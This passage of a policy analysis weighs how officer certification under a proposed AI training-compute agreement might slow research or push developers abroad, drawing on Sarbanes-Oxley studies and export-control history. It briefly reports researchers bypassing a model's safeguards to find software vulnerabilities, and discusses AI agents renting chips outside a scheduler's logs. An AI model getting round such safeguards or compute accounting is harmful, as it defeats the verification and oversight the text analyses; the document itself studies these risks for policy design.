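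Software can rank the declarations. Fox hoped in 2004 that filtering tools would separate useful reports from the rest, and current AI models can read thousands of declarations and compare them with chip registers and purchase records at little cost. This makes over-declaration much less of a threat than it was when people had to read every report. Ranking helps only if the declarations contain information that distinguishes one run from another, and developers can use the same models to fill a form with plausible detail. A verifier should avoid relying on a developer's own model to judge that developer's declarations.

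Developers may learn which answers lead to an inspection and avoid giving them. The verifier can guard against this by choosing some runs at random. In the example, it could inspect the 80 highest-ranked runs, which contain 12 breaches, and pick the other 20 at random from the remaining runs, including those nobody flagged. It would find almost as many breaches as it would by inspecting the 100 highest-ranked runs, and no developer could be sure that a run with a clean form would escape inspection.

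## Whether personal liability slows research

A signer who fears prosecution may slow research as well as over-declare. Compliance may take staff time and money that would otherwise go into experiments, and finished plans may wait for approval. Some projects may never start because the signer is afraid to answer for them.

The agreement is meant to slow some research. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 operations, so stopping a project that needs 5 × 10^24 is an intended effect. Developers may carry out a run of 10^23 once inspectors approve it, and they would have to wait for that approval even if no officer had to sign anything. The certification duty has a side effect only when it further delays or prevents permitted research. For example, lawyers might delay an approved run by another two weeks, or the signer might cancel it for fear that the operation count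 is wrong.

### Investment after Sarbanes-Oxley

Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, in *Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking*, compared listed American companies between 1994 and 2006 with British and Canadian companies that were not subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act because they had no shares listed in the United States. After 2002, the American companies cut their combined spending on research and capital projects relative to the foreign ones and held more cash. Their share prices also became less volatile, a sign that they were taking fewer risks.

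The changes were larger at big companies and at those that had spent heavily on research before the act. Frontier AI developers fit both descriptions. But Bargeron and colleagues link these differences to section 404, the assessment of internal controls, which they expect to cost more in complex companies with specialised knowledge. They also accept that another cause specific to the United States might explain the decline, though they knew of none.

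Albuquerque and Zhu (2018) re-examined this comparison in *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?* and found that the decline had begun in 1999. The Act, passed in 2002, cannot have started the decline, although it may have prolonged it.

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2013) found in *Corporate Governance Reform and Executive Incentives* that, after the act, chief executives' pay depended less on company performance and gave them less reason to take risks. Companies also spent less on research, capital projects and acquisitions, and the drop was bigger than the change in pay would explain. They attribute part of the drop to the greater personal consequences executives faced for taking risks. They also link lower investment to weaker operating performance, which suggests that companies gave up some worthwhile projects.

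This is probably the closest research on Sarbanes-Oxley comes to detecting fear among signers. However, the personal cost is inferred from what the pay contracts leave unexplained, which could also reflect new board rules, extra paperwork or the 2001 recession.

### Separating the signature from the audit

At larger companies, section 404 also requires an outside auditor to test the internal controls and report on the managers' yearly assessment. The threshold is $75 million of "public float", the market value of the shares that insiders do not hold. Companies above it began complying in late 2004. The SEC repeatedly postponed the requirements for smaller companies, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the audit.

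Researchers have used the public-float threshold for audits to measure the effects of section 404, but it cannot isolate the effects of certification, because chief executives on both sides of it sign the same certificates and face the same prison terms. If a company with a public float of $80 million cuts its research and one with $70 million does not, the difference may come from the audit but not from certification. Comparisons with foreign companies include the effects of certification but cannot separate them from those of audits and new board rules, because American companies became subject to all three within a few years.

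Peter Iliev's *The effect of SOX section 404* (2010) compared companies on either side of the compliance threshold. Section 404 made reported earnings more conservative but, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies. The abstract of an early version, quoted in Sequence Inc.'s *Audit fees and Sarbanes-Oxley* (2007), estimated that the requirement raised average annual audit fees from $370,700 to $882,300.

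Most of that increase probably came from the auditor's work. Kinney and Shepardson (2011) studied small companies as the rules reached them between 2003 and 2008. Disclosures of weaknesses rose when an auditor first examined a company's controls, but they rose about as much when managers first reported without an audit. The first audits more than doubled fees. A statement from managers can therefore reveal problems fairly cheaply, which is encouraging for certification. An AI developer's signer might still want an outside audit for protection, in which case the duty would bring some of the audit's cost.

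The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, examined more recent costs in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025). It found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year a company lost its exemption. They had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, as some companies paid auditors to check their controls early. The figures come from fewer than 100 companies, and GAO warns that they do not represent all listed companies. They also cover total audit fees, because auditors rarely bill separately for section 404 work.

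Companies also spend money on their own staff and software. GAO cites a 2023 survey by the consultancy Protiviti in which companies with one location spent about $700,000 a year on internal compliance, and those with ten or more spent about $1.6 million. Small companies paid less than large ones in total but more relative to their assets. One small biotechnology company expected that losing its exemption would double its $500,000 audit fee and add $400,000 in internal costs.

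An extra $219,000 a year would take about 4 percent of the budget of an AI laboratory with $5 million, but only 0.004 percent of the budget of a developer spending $5 billion. The larger developer would pay more to comply, but its costs would have to be about a thousand times higher to take the same share. Compliance costs are therefore a serious objection to applying the duty to university laboratories and start-ups, but a weak one to applying it to the largest developers. Much of the money would go on logging chip use, which the agreement would require anyway.

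The evidence on how section 404 affected research is contradictory. Albuquerque and Zhu followed 455 small companies from 2002 to 2005 and found that those subject to section 404 increased their investment, including research, more than exempt companies did. Those companies also got larger bank loans with less collateral, perhaps because lenders trusted their accounts more. But Huasheng Gao and Jin Zhang (2018) found that companies subject to section 404 produced significantly fewer patents, and that other patents cited theirs less often.

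Both results could be true if companies kept spending but chose safer projects. Gao and Zhang found a larger drop in patents at companies with a high risk of being sued. Consistent with this, Albuquerque and Zhu found that companies with a lower risk were among those that invested more. Legal risk may therefore have made some companies more cautious, although the risk was mostly of costly lawsuits, not prison.

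### Companies that stayed below the limit

A company can also avoid a rule by staying just below the size at which it applies. Economists call the resulting cluster of companies "bunching". They measure it by counting the companies of each size, fitting a smooth curve to the counts away from the threshold, and checking whether there are more companies just below the threshold than the curve predicts.

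*Estimating the Compliance Costs of Sarbox Section 404(B)* (Dharmapala, 2016) tests for clustering at a public float of $75 million, using nearly 161,000 annual reports of float. It finds no detectable cluster before Sarbanes-Oxley. Afterwards, 257 more reports fell between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,334 predicted, an excess of 19 percent. Some companies clustered just below $75 million and others at around $70 million, possibly to leave room for a jump in the share price on the day that determined their float.

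The bunching was strongest from 2003 to 2009 and had almost disappeared in the 2010 to 2015 period. One reason may be that audits became cheaper after regulators dropped some required procedures in 2007.

The effect on research depends more on how companies stayed small enough to avoid the rules than on how many did so. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) found that exempt companies invested less and paid more cash to shareholders. These companies also disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings in the quarter when the SEC's rules measured their float, the market value of their publicly held shares, which would have pushed down the share price. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) found that companies clustered just below floats of $25 million, $75 million and $700 million, where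 different rules began to apply. Companies near these thresholds in the data mainly replaced shares with debt and did not change their operations. If so, avoiding the rules reduced research little or not at all.

This disagreement also affects how reliable Albuquerque and Zhu's result is. Their exempt group was made up of companies that stayed below $75 million for three years in a row. If some of those companies cut investment to stay below that threshold, companies above it would seem to invest more by comparison, even if section 404 had discouraged their investment too. If the exempt companies only took on debt, the comparison is more reliable.

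In the published version of their paper, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) estimate that each rule costs companies near the thresholds 1.2 to 1.8 percent of their market value. For a company worth $100 million, that is $1.2 million to $1.8 million. Dharmapala's first estimate, for the audit rule alone, was about $6 million over the years a company might expect to stay exempt. Both estimates depend on assumptions about how much it costs a company to stay small, so the evidence that bunching occurs is stronger than the evidence for the size of the costs behind it.

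### Training runs just below a limit

An agreement on AI would give developers at least one limit to stay below, but proposals differ on what it should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify limits. The outright bans in those four start at between 10^24 and 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference. The draft by Scher and colleagues is the strictest.

At the higher limits, there may be too few models to detect bunching. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports that by April 2025 about 30 public models had used more than 10^25 operations in training, and only two had used more than 10^26. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26. Even with 165 models, a handful just below a limit could easily be chance, whereas Dharmapala had thousands of observations near the threshold. A verifier would learn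 more from the smaller runs near 10^22, where the draft begins to require approval.

Bunching of training runs just below 10^22 operations would mostly be a side effect of the approval process. A laboratory planning a run of 1.2 × 10^22 operations might cut it to 9.5 × 10^21 so that it could start at once. Losing a fifth of the computation usually makes a model only slightly worse, but the cut would matter more if the experiment was meant to test what happens at the larger size.

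Runs just below the upper limit of 10^24 would show that developers were obeying the ban, and a wider margin would show fear of liability. An officer who worries about a 20 percent counting error, as in the earlier example, would cap runs at 8 × 10^23, much as some companies kept their float near $70 million. The draft leaves penalties to each country, so their effects could be compared. If runs stayed further below the limit in countries that imprison signers than in countries that only fine companies, fear of prison would be a likely reason. Better measurement would bring runs closer to the limit under either penalty.

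Like the companies that replaced shares with debt, developers might also keep the amount of computation that counts toward the limit low without doing less research. They could move computation from a model's initial training to later training, or from training to running the finished model. The draft partly prevents this by limiting further training of an existing model to 10^23 operations. The officer who signs the certification would also have good reason to avoid it, since a prosecutor could present it as evidence that the officer knew about the limit and tried to get around it.

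### Deemed exports

American export rules can delay work inside a single office. If sending some source code to India would need a licence, an engineer also needs one to show it to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or refugees.

Commerce Department regulations give the government 90 days to decide a license application or refer it to the President, but some steps, such as checks on the recipient, don't count toward that limit, so the wait can be longer. A 90-day wait would take up a quarter of a one-year project. Processing times measure only part of the delay to research, because a laboratory may give the work to someone else or redesign the project to avoid applying, and neither decision appears in the licensing figures.

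Fundamental research is exempt. This means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists would ordinarily publish and share widely, and which the researchers have not agreed to keep secret, even in part, for commercial or national security reasons. The exemption covers what the research produces, but not controlled technology that the team brings in from outside. University groups that plan to publish everything can usually rely on the exemption, while commercial developers that keep their models and training methods secret mostly cannot.

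An agreement on training could not simply copy this exemption, because a developer's plan to publish the model would not make a run above the limit any safer. It could instead protect academic research with an exemption based on the size of training runs. The draft already leaves runs below 10^22 operations free of oversight, and a certification duty could exempt organisations that never exceed that level.

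### The June 2026 directive on Claude

In June 2026, the US government applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released on 9 June. GT Law's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model. The two shared the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

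The directive arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models, inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, though its other models remained available.

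Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Americans lost access too because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government had acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

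On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

The order directly interrupted researchers' access, but how much it slowed research is unknown. Anthropic did not report in its two announcements which internal projects stopped or how its foreign staff worked in the meantime. Customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, so projects that needed Fable's full ability may have stalled while others continued on the weaker model.

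Some critics expected the damage to last longer than the order, though their claims came without figures. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories would return to China. After the government lifted the controls, Andrew Bloster of the software security company Black Duck described a "chilling effect" in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, saying that security leaders had become wary of depending on models that could disappear from the market.

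The episode is weak evidence about certification. No officer had to sign a compliance statement, and the directive restricted the use of finished models, not their training. Wilfully ignoring it could have led to prison, but the threat of a large fine would very likely have been enough to make a company obey a direct government order.

The Anthropic case is better evidence of how missing records can widen a restriction. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality immediately, it could have kept the models running for Americans. Similarly, a developer could learn that some runs had used unlogged rented chips but be unable to tell which. A careful signer might then stop every run, including those well within the limit. In that case, better records would protect research more effectively than a milder penalty.

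### Experiments that run side by side

Large AI laboratories run many experiments at once, and most use very little computing compared with the limit. An experiment recorded at 10^20 operations would have to be 10,000 times larger than recorded to break a ban at 10^24, so no sensible signer would cancel it over a 20 percent error. Fear of liability should therefore affect mainly the runs close to a limit. SB 1047 was different because the signer also had to vouch for the developer's safeguards.

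Small runs can add up, however, and an officer who saw only the separate stages of a model's training could miss a breach. The records therefore need to link the stages of each model's training.

The draft's approval threshold would affect many more experiments than its ban. A thousand H100 chips reach 10^22 operations in under three hours, so an experiment that a large laboratory considers routine could need written permission from inspectors. The certificate would add the simpler task of confirming that each such run had permission, so most of the delay would come from waiting for the inspectors.

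Waiting for approval slows research most when each experiment depends on the one before. If a laboratory has 50 unrelated experiments ready and one is held up, its researchers and chips can move to the others. But a project that needs ten three-day runs in sequence takes 30 days if no approval is required, and 50 if an officer takes two days to approve each run. If the officer instead takes two days to approve the whole plan at the start, the project takes 32 days.

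AI agents make the difference much larger. Agents can now write the code for an experiment, start the run, read the results and begin the next one with little human help. If each of the ten runs takes three hours, an agent can finish the sequence in 30 hours. A two-day wait before each run would stretch that to about three weeks, while a single two-day wait for approval at the start would bring it to just over three days. A rule designed for experiments that people plan by hand could slow automated research many times over, even if each approval took no more of the officer's time.

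Approval in advance would work only if the agent could not exceed the plan. A developer could set a limit in its scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips. The scheduler would add up all training on each model and refuse any job that would take the total above, say, 8 × 10^23 operations. Researchers and agents could start jobs within the limit without asking, unless a job needed inspectors' approval. The officer would certify that the limit had been in place and that nobody had bypassed it, which is easier to check than thousands of separate decisions.

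An agent with a budget could still rent chips from a cloud provider that the scheduler does not control. GT Law describes a similar problem under the June directive, where autonomous agents and other internal tools can send requests to a controlled model automatically, so a company may have to trace connections that no employee uses directly. A signer would need to trace rented computing in the same way.

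If engineers warn that agents can rent chips outside the logs, an officer who signs the certification without having anyone check faces as much risk of liability under a recklessness standard as the officer in the earlier example who forgot the engineer's message. The officer could reduce that risk by removing the agents' ability to rent chips, or by giving them a fixed allowance that appears in the logs. The allowance would interfere less with research.

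## Whether companies left US stock markets after Sarbanes-Oxley

A company can avoid a certification duty by staying out of the market where it applies. Sarbanes-Oxley covers foreign companies that list their shares on American exchanges, and in the years after 2002 many bankers and politicians expected such companies to avoid New York or leave it for London and Hong Kong. The consultancy McKinsey argued this in the City of New York's *Sustaining New York's and the US' Global Financial Services Leadership*, a study for Mayor Michael Bloomberg and Senator Charles Schumer. The American share of the world's initial public offerings (companies' first sales of shares to the public), measured by value, had fallen by about two-thirds between 2001 and the first ten months of 2006. McKinsey attributed the fall partly to deeper capital markets in Europe and Asia, and partly to foreign companies' worries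 about section 404 and an unpredictable legal system. In their covering letter, Bloomberg and Schumer warned that New York would lose its place as the world's financial capital within ten years if nobody acted.

Critics of the act also noted that 24 of the 25 largest public offerings of 2005 took place outside the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sarbanes-Oxley and the Competitive Position of U.S. Stock Markets*. But most of the decline in the US share of offerings came before the act. The D&O Diary's *Regulatory Reform* (2006) put that share at about 60 percent in 1996, less than 6 percent in 2001 and about 15 percent in 2005. Five of the largest offerings of 2005 were sales of state-owned companies in China and France, where politics probably influenced the choice of exchange. McKinsey's figures show a fall after 2001 and the Diary's show a rise, so the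 trend depends on the measure. Neither set accounts for changes in the kinds of companies selling shares.

### Porsche's refusal

Porsche is the clearest case of a company that stayed out of US markets because of the certification requirement itself. In October 2002, the German carmaker dropped its plan to list in New York. It said the "decisive factor" was that its chief executive and finance chief would have to swear to the accounts and could go to prison for 20 years over false information, according to The Independent's *Porsche drops plans for New York listing* (2002). Porsche argued that this clashed with German law, which makes the whole management board responsible for the accounts, together with the supervisory board and the auditors. A spokesman told Time (2002) that hundreds of employees helped to finalise the accounts.

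Porsche gave up little by refusing to list in New York, and its executives avoided the threat of prison. Its chairman, Wendelin Wiedeking, said that a listing "would not bring many advantages to us or our shareholders", as quoted in IndustryWeek's *Porsche Abandons Plans For Listing On NYSE* (2002). A family controlled the company, which had €1.72 billion in cash, according to Institutional Investor's *The Road Less Traveled*. Americans bought almost half of its cars, and Porsche could keep selling to them without a US listing. Refusing would have been harder for a company that needed American investors.

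### What it took to leave

A company cross-lists when it lists its shares on a foreign exchange as well as one at home. A company that cross-lists in New York must register with the SEC and comply with American securities law, including the Sarbanes-Oxley certification requirements. It can take its shares off the exchange fairly easily, but it must keep reporting to the SEC until it deregisters.

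Until 2007, a foreign company could generally deregister only if fewer than 300 American residents held its shares. A company cannot control who buys its shares, so a large one might never qualify. Even a company that qualified could often only suspend its reporting, and had to resume it if the number of American holders rose above 300. The SEC acknowledged that companies could find it difficult to leave even when few American investors were interested in them.

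In March 2007, the SEC adopted a rule based on trading volume instead. A foreign company could now deregister if less than 5 percent of worldwide trading in its shares over the past year was in the United States. A company above that level could delist, wait 12 months while its US trading fell, and then deregister. Because deregistering was harder before 2007, departures in those earlier years are weak evidence of how many companies wanted to leave. Companies that had not yet listed in the United States were free to decide whether to do so, and their choices are better evidence for that period.

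### Where new companies listed

Piotroski and Srinivasan (2008), in *Regulation and Bonding*, studied 1,021 listings by foreign companies in the United States or Britain between June 1995 and June 2006. Britain protected investors about as well but did not impose Sarbanes-Oxley. They modelled the choice between the two countries using the company's size, profits, industry and home country, and conditions on each exchange at the time. They then tested whether similar companies chose differently after the act.

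After Sarbanes-Oxley, companies became about 16 percent less likely on average to list in the United States, but the decline was among smaller companies. Piotroski and Srinivasan found no detectable change among companies big enough for the New York Stock Exchange. Companies choosing between Nasdaq, the second big American exchange, and London's Main Market became about 1 percent more likely to choose Nasdaq. Smaller companies choosing between Nasdaq and London's Alternative Investment Market (AIM), which has much lighter rules, became about 28 percent less likely to list in the United States.

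Piotroski and Srinivasan also used companies' listing choices before the act to predict where later companies would list. Companies that looked like candidates for a US listing but chose London were worth about $36.5 billion in total, and four-fifths of them had gone to AIM. Companies worth $24.6 billion listed in the United States although the model predicted London. If those figures are right, American exchanges lost a net total of roughly $12 billion in listings over almost four years, less than the value of many individual large companies.

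AIM was growing quickly for reasons unrelated to the act, so it is hard to say how much of the loss the act caused. Piotroski and Srinivasan adjusted for this growth using the number of British companies joining AIM, since those companies were not escaping American law. The adjustment may not be enough, because the London exchange was also advertising itself abroad as a way to avoid Sarbanes-Oxley. In the exchange's own survey of 80 newly listed companies, 90 percent of those that had considered an American listing said the act made London more attractive.

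Foreign companies' officers had to sign certificates from 2002, but the SEC did not apply section 404 to any foreign company until financial years ending after 15 July 2006. Small foreign companies were already turning away from Nasdaq before any of them had to report under section 404. Fear of signing could explain some of this. But a company chooses an exchange for many years, so its managers would have considered the coming cost of section 404 too.

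### How strict rules can attract companies

Nearly all the companies that listed in the United States when the model predicted they would not came from emerging economies. Economists explain this as bonding, in which a company submits to strict foreign law so that investors will trust it.

Suppose a family controls a company in a country with weak courts, and wants outsiders to put up $100 million for a project that will return $115 million. Investors expect the family to divert 20 percent of the returns to itself, which would leave them only $92 million, so they refuse. If a New York listing would cut the expected diversion to 5 percent, they would get back about $109 million, and some would invest. The listing would limit how much the family could take for itself, but would let it build a project it could not otherwise have funded.

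A foreign company can list its shares in the US to commit itself to treating investors fairly, which is called bonding. A stricter law can make such a listing more valuable because it makes the commitment more believable. It helps less if the company comes from a country whose courts investors already trust, and not at all if the company is controlled by a family that needs no outside money. Porsche was rich and subject to German law, so it had little use for bonding.

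### Whether a New York listing lost value

If Sarbanes-Oxley did more harm than good to foreign companies, investors should have paid less for the shares of companies subject to it. *Has New York Become Less Competitive in Global Markets?* (Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, 2007) compared the values of companies listed on American exchanges with those of companies that had no foreign listing, allowing for growth, size, industry and country. It measured each company's value as the market value of its shares plus its debts, divided by the book value of its assets. The sample grew from about 2,800 companies in 1990 to 7,300 in 2005.

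From 1990 to 2001, a company with an American exchange listing was worth an average of 17.5 percent more than one without, compared with 14.3 percent more from 2002 to 2005. This drop could easily have been due to chance. A London listing brought no premium in any year, which suggests that companies could not get the same trust under London's lighter rules.

Doidge and colleagues also doubted that AIM was drawing companies away from New York. The median company joining AIM had assets of $11.5 million, and 5.5 percent of the companies joining Nasdaq were smaller than that. But their database missed most AIM companies. Piotroski and Srinivasan collected accounts by hand and found that 159 of the 303 foreign companies on AIM would have qualified for Nasdaq. Piotroski and Srinivasan's evidence is better for small companies, and the two studies agree about large ones.

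The legal scholar Kate Litvak reached a different conclusion about the premium in *Long-Term Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on Cross-Listing Premia* (2007). Some foreign shares trade in the United States outside the main exchanges, in ways that do not bring the company under Sarbanes-Oxley. Litvak matched 340 companies subject to the act and 591 exempt ones with similar companies from the same countries that had no American listing, then tracked the difference in value within each pair month by month. After the act, the premium fell by about 30 percent among companies subject to it and by about 20 percent among exempt ones. She estimates that the decline associated with Sarbanes-Oxley was the difference between the two, about 10 percentage points.

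The two results conflict less than they seem to. The premium fell from 17.5 to 14.3 percent, a loss of nearly a fifth. Doidge and colleagues had only twelve yearly figures before the act and four after it, and the figures varied so much that even a real fall of this size would have been hard to tell from chance. Litvak's monthly data on the same companies can reveal smaller changes, and her subtraction removes the effect of whatever was hurting all foreign shares traded in the United States.

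Litvak's method assumes that the exempt companies faced the same other pressures as the rest. They may not have, because their shares traded in different markets among different investors. She accepts that she cannot show that the act caused the decline, and mentions growing competition from companies' home markets as another possible reason. She also finds that profitable companies and those from well-governed countries lost more, while fast-growing companies from badly governed countries may have gained, which is roughly what the bonding explanation predicts.

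Studies of share prices on the days when Congress and the SEC made their decisions also disagree. According to *An Examination of the Impact of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on Cross-Listed Foreign*, companies subject to the act lost about 10 percent of their value on average, and exempt ones lost nothing. But Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2008), in *Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?*, found that such results depended on the market index used for comparison. Signs of harm tended to appear when the index weighted small and large companies equally, which again suggests that the burden fell mainly on small companies.

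### Who left once leaving was easy

In the six months after the SEC adopted its new rule, 59 foreign companies filed to deregister, according to VoxEU. Some companies had been waiting to leave, but not many. The final version of *Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?* (Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, 2010) counts 63 voluntary deregistrations in 2007, 28 of them in June, when the rule took effect. It counts 18 in 2008 and 13 in 2009 up to mid-December. The financial crisis may have delayed some plans, but a large group of companies waiting to leave would have produced more departures than that.

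Between 2002 and 2008, 141 foreign companies left US stock markets, a number equal to about 15 percent of the 950 foreign listings on American exchanges at the end of 2001. Some of these companies would have left even without Sarbanes-Oxley.

Some companies carried out their threats to leave. In November 2004, the Financial Times reported that at least half of the 13 large German companies listed in New York wanted to withdraw, according to DW's *German Firms Want to Drop US Listings* (2004). That figure came from one board member's informal soundings. Seven German companies of various sizes had deregistered under the new rule by the end of 2008, and Bayer was among the companies that left during the period.

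Why foreign companies left matters as much as how many did. A company's share price should rise on the news if it is leaving to save money, because all its shareholders benefit. The price should fall if its managers or controlling family want to escape scrutiny, because the other shareholders lose. Doidge and colleagues found that prices fell on average when companies announced their departure under the old rule, and barely moved under the new one. Compared with foreign companies that stayed, those that left were growing more slowly and were returning money to investors instead of raising it, so they no longer needed the benefits of a New York listing. How much Sarbanes-Oxley seemed to have hurt a company's share price did not predict whether it would leave.

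Some evidence suggests that Sarbanes-Oxley did drive companies away. Companies whose shares had lost more value because of the act gained more when the SEC made it easier to leave, as one would expect if the act was a burden on them. Air France, British Airways and Bayer also left, even though they were likely to need outside money again.

Yang, Carr and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of the impact of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on the attractiveness*, concluded that companies left more to protect the benefits of managers and controlling shareholders from scrutiny than to avoid compliance costs. Companies that left had weaker governance than those that stayed, and their share prices fell significantly when they announced they were leaving. An earlier version of the study covered 84 companies and put the fall at 1.1 percent over three days. When Congress passed the act, the same companies'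 shares had reacted less badly than others, perhaps because investors hoped it would restrain the people in charge.

If developers behaved similarly, some of those most eager to escape certification would have something to hide. A verifier could treat a planned departure as a reason to inspect the developer's chips and records before they left the country. Yang and colleagues describe an average, though, and a developer might also leave because it wanted to train a larger model than the agreement allowed.

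### American companies that went private

An American company could escape most of Sarbanes-Oxley without going abroad by letting a private buyer take its shares off the market. In *Going-Private Decisions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley examined how often listed companies were taken over by private buyers rather than by other listed companies. They compared the change among American targets after the act with the change among foreign targets, which the act did not cover. This comparison accounts for the worldwide boom in private equity, which cheap borrowing would have encouraged even without the act.

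The results suggest that the act drove small American companies out of the public market during its first year but had little effect on larger ones. Executives knew least that year about how prosecutors would use the new criminal penalties, so fear of prosecution may have contributed. But small companies also faced new bills for lawyers and auditors, and the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

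Other American companies "went dark", meaning they deregistered but kept their outside shareholders. Doidge and colleagues cite research showing that these companies' share prices dropped sharply, largely because insiders could now take more for themselves. Neither route would help an AI developer if the agreement also covered private companies.

### From a listing to a laboratory

The 2007 prediction that companies would leave US stock markets because of Sarbanes-Oxley was mostly wrong about large companies and partly right about small ones. This would make start-ups a bigger concern than the largest developers under an AI agreement if choosing where to train were like choosing where to list, but the two choices differ in several ways.

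A company can move its stock listing more easily than a developer can move its AI training. Bayer could leave the New York exchange without moving a factory, whereas a developer that wants to train abroad needs chips, electricity and staff there. Companies are more likely to avoid a duty when doing so is easy, so in this respect the stock market evidence overstates the risk that developers will move training abroad. If most large companies stayed in New York even when leaving had become fairly easy, a certification duty alone seems unlikely to make a large developer rebuild its data centres elsewhere.

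Sarbanes-Oxley did not forbid anything that an honest company wanted to do, but an agreement with a limit of 10^24 operations would forbid the project that a frontier developer most wants to carry out. The gain from leaving could therefore be many times larger than the cost of an audit. Most of that gain would come from escaping the limit, whatever the penalty for a false certificate.

Companies listed in New York also benefited from obeying the law, because investors paid extra for shares under American law. A developer inside the agreement might likewise win the trust of governments, hospitals and banks that want proof of where a model came from, but nobody has measured whether such customers would pay more for a certified model. Investors might prefer a developer that was free to train larger models. Parties to the agreement could create a benefit themselves, for example by buying AI services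 only from certified developers.

All these studies measure the effect of Sarbanes-Oxley as a whole, which included section 404, a ban on company loans to executives, and American inspection of foreign auditors as well as the certificates. Porsche specifically objected to the signature, but most companies did not have to say which part they disliked. Foreign executives may also have had less to fear from signing than American ones. Piotroski and Srinivasan cite research from 2004 which found that the SEC had not effectively enforced American law against foreign companies. A foreign chief executive who signed a certificate in 2005 therefore took a much smaller risk than a developer's officer would if a verifier inspected every quarter and prosecutors acted on what it found.

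## Whether export controls moved work abroad

A company can leave a stock exchange without moving its work, but to escape an export control it usually has to change where it does some of that work or who does it. Export controls therefore resemble limits on AI training more closely than stock market rules do, and breaking them can also lead to prison. But they restrict transfers of goods and knowledge to foreigners, so a company that never exports can mostly ignore them. Any work they moved abroad is evidence about the effects of criminal trade rules in general, and only indirect evidence about the effects of requiring an officer to sign a certification.

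People who warn that a rule will "drive an industry abroad" may mean that regulated companies will move, or that they will stay but lose customers to foreign rivals. Under an agreement on training, a developer that moved to a country outside the agreement would take its staff and chips out of the verifier's reach. If the developer stayed and foreign rivals grew, the verifier could keep inspecting the developer, but more of the world's training would happen where the verifier had no inspectors.

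### Satellites on the arms list

In the mid-1990s, the United States began licensing exports of communications satellites as civilian goods. Congress reversed this in 1998, after reports that American manufacturers had helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches. The new law treated all satellites and their parts as weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market*. The Department of Commerce transferred licensing of communications satellites to the State Department on 15 March 1999. A European manufacturer that used even one controlled American part now needed American permission to launch its satellite from China, and could not expect to get it.

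American manufacturers warned that customers would buy from Europe instead, and orders soon fell. Clayton Mowry, of the industry's trade association, reported in *Common Ground* (2000) that American companies won 75 percent of contracts for commercial geostationary satellites between 1995 and 1999, but only 38 percent in the first seven months of 2000. According to TerraDaily, a later industry study put the figure for all of 2000 at 45 percent and estimated that Californian manufacturers had lost $1.2 billion in contracts.

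The 45 percent comes from only 13 American orders and 16 European ones. Satellite Today's *European Satellite Builders Beat US Rivals* (2001) counted 15 European orders, and reported that Lockheed Martin apparently had three more that its customers had not let it announce. With those three orders and the lower European count, American companies would have 16 of 31 orders, or 52 percent. That is still well below 75 percent, but a few contracts can change a single year's share by several points.

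Longer comparisons also show a decline, though its size varies between them. The Space Review put the average American share at 83 percent before the 1999 change and 50 percent afterwards. The think tank CSIS used a baseline of 63 percent for 1996 to 1998. Satellite Today's *ITAR* (2008) reports the trade association's figure of 61 percent for 2000, far above the 45 percent for orders that year. Some of these figures probably measure revenue rather than orders, and revenue arrives over the years it takes to build a satellite.

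The State Department blamed stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites as well as regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. Worldwide revenue from satellite manufacturing was also falling, but weak demand would explain a fall in American sales better than a fall in the American share of sales. The clearest evidence that the rule mattered comes from China. The Space Review found that Chinese operators had bought no satellites subject to American export rules since the change and had chosen European ones instead. Technical faults would probably not have deterred every Chinese buyer while half of the world market still bought American satellites.

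European companies also learned to do without American parts, though not always completely. Rick Fleeter, founder of the American small-satellite company AeroAstro, told Satellite Today that if the United States had been a more open supplier, "nobody would have developed their own star tracker". The Franco-Italian manufacturer Thales Alenia Space sold satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. Thales dropped the product in 2013, after the American component maker Aeroflex turned out to have supplied controlled parts without the required licences.

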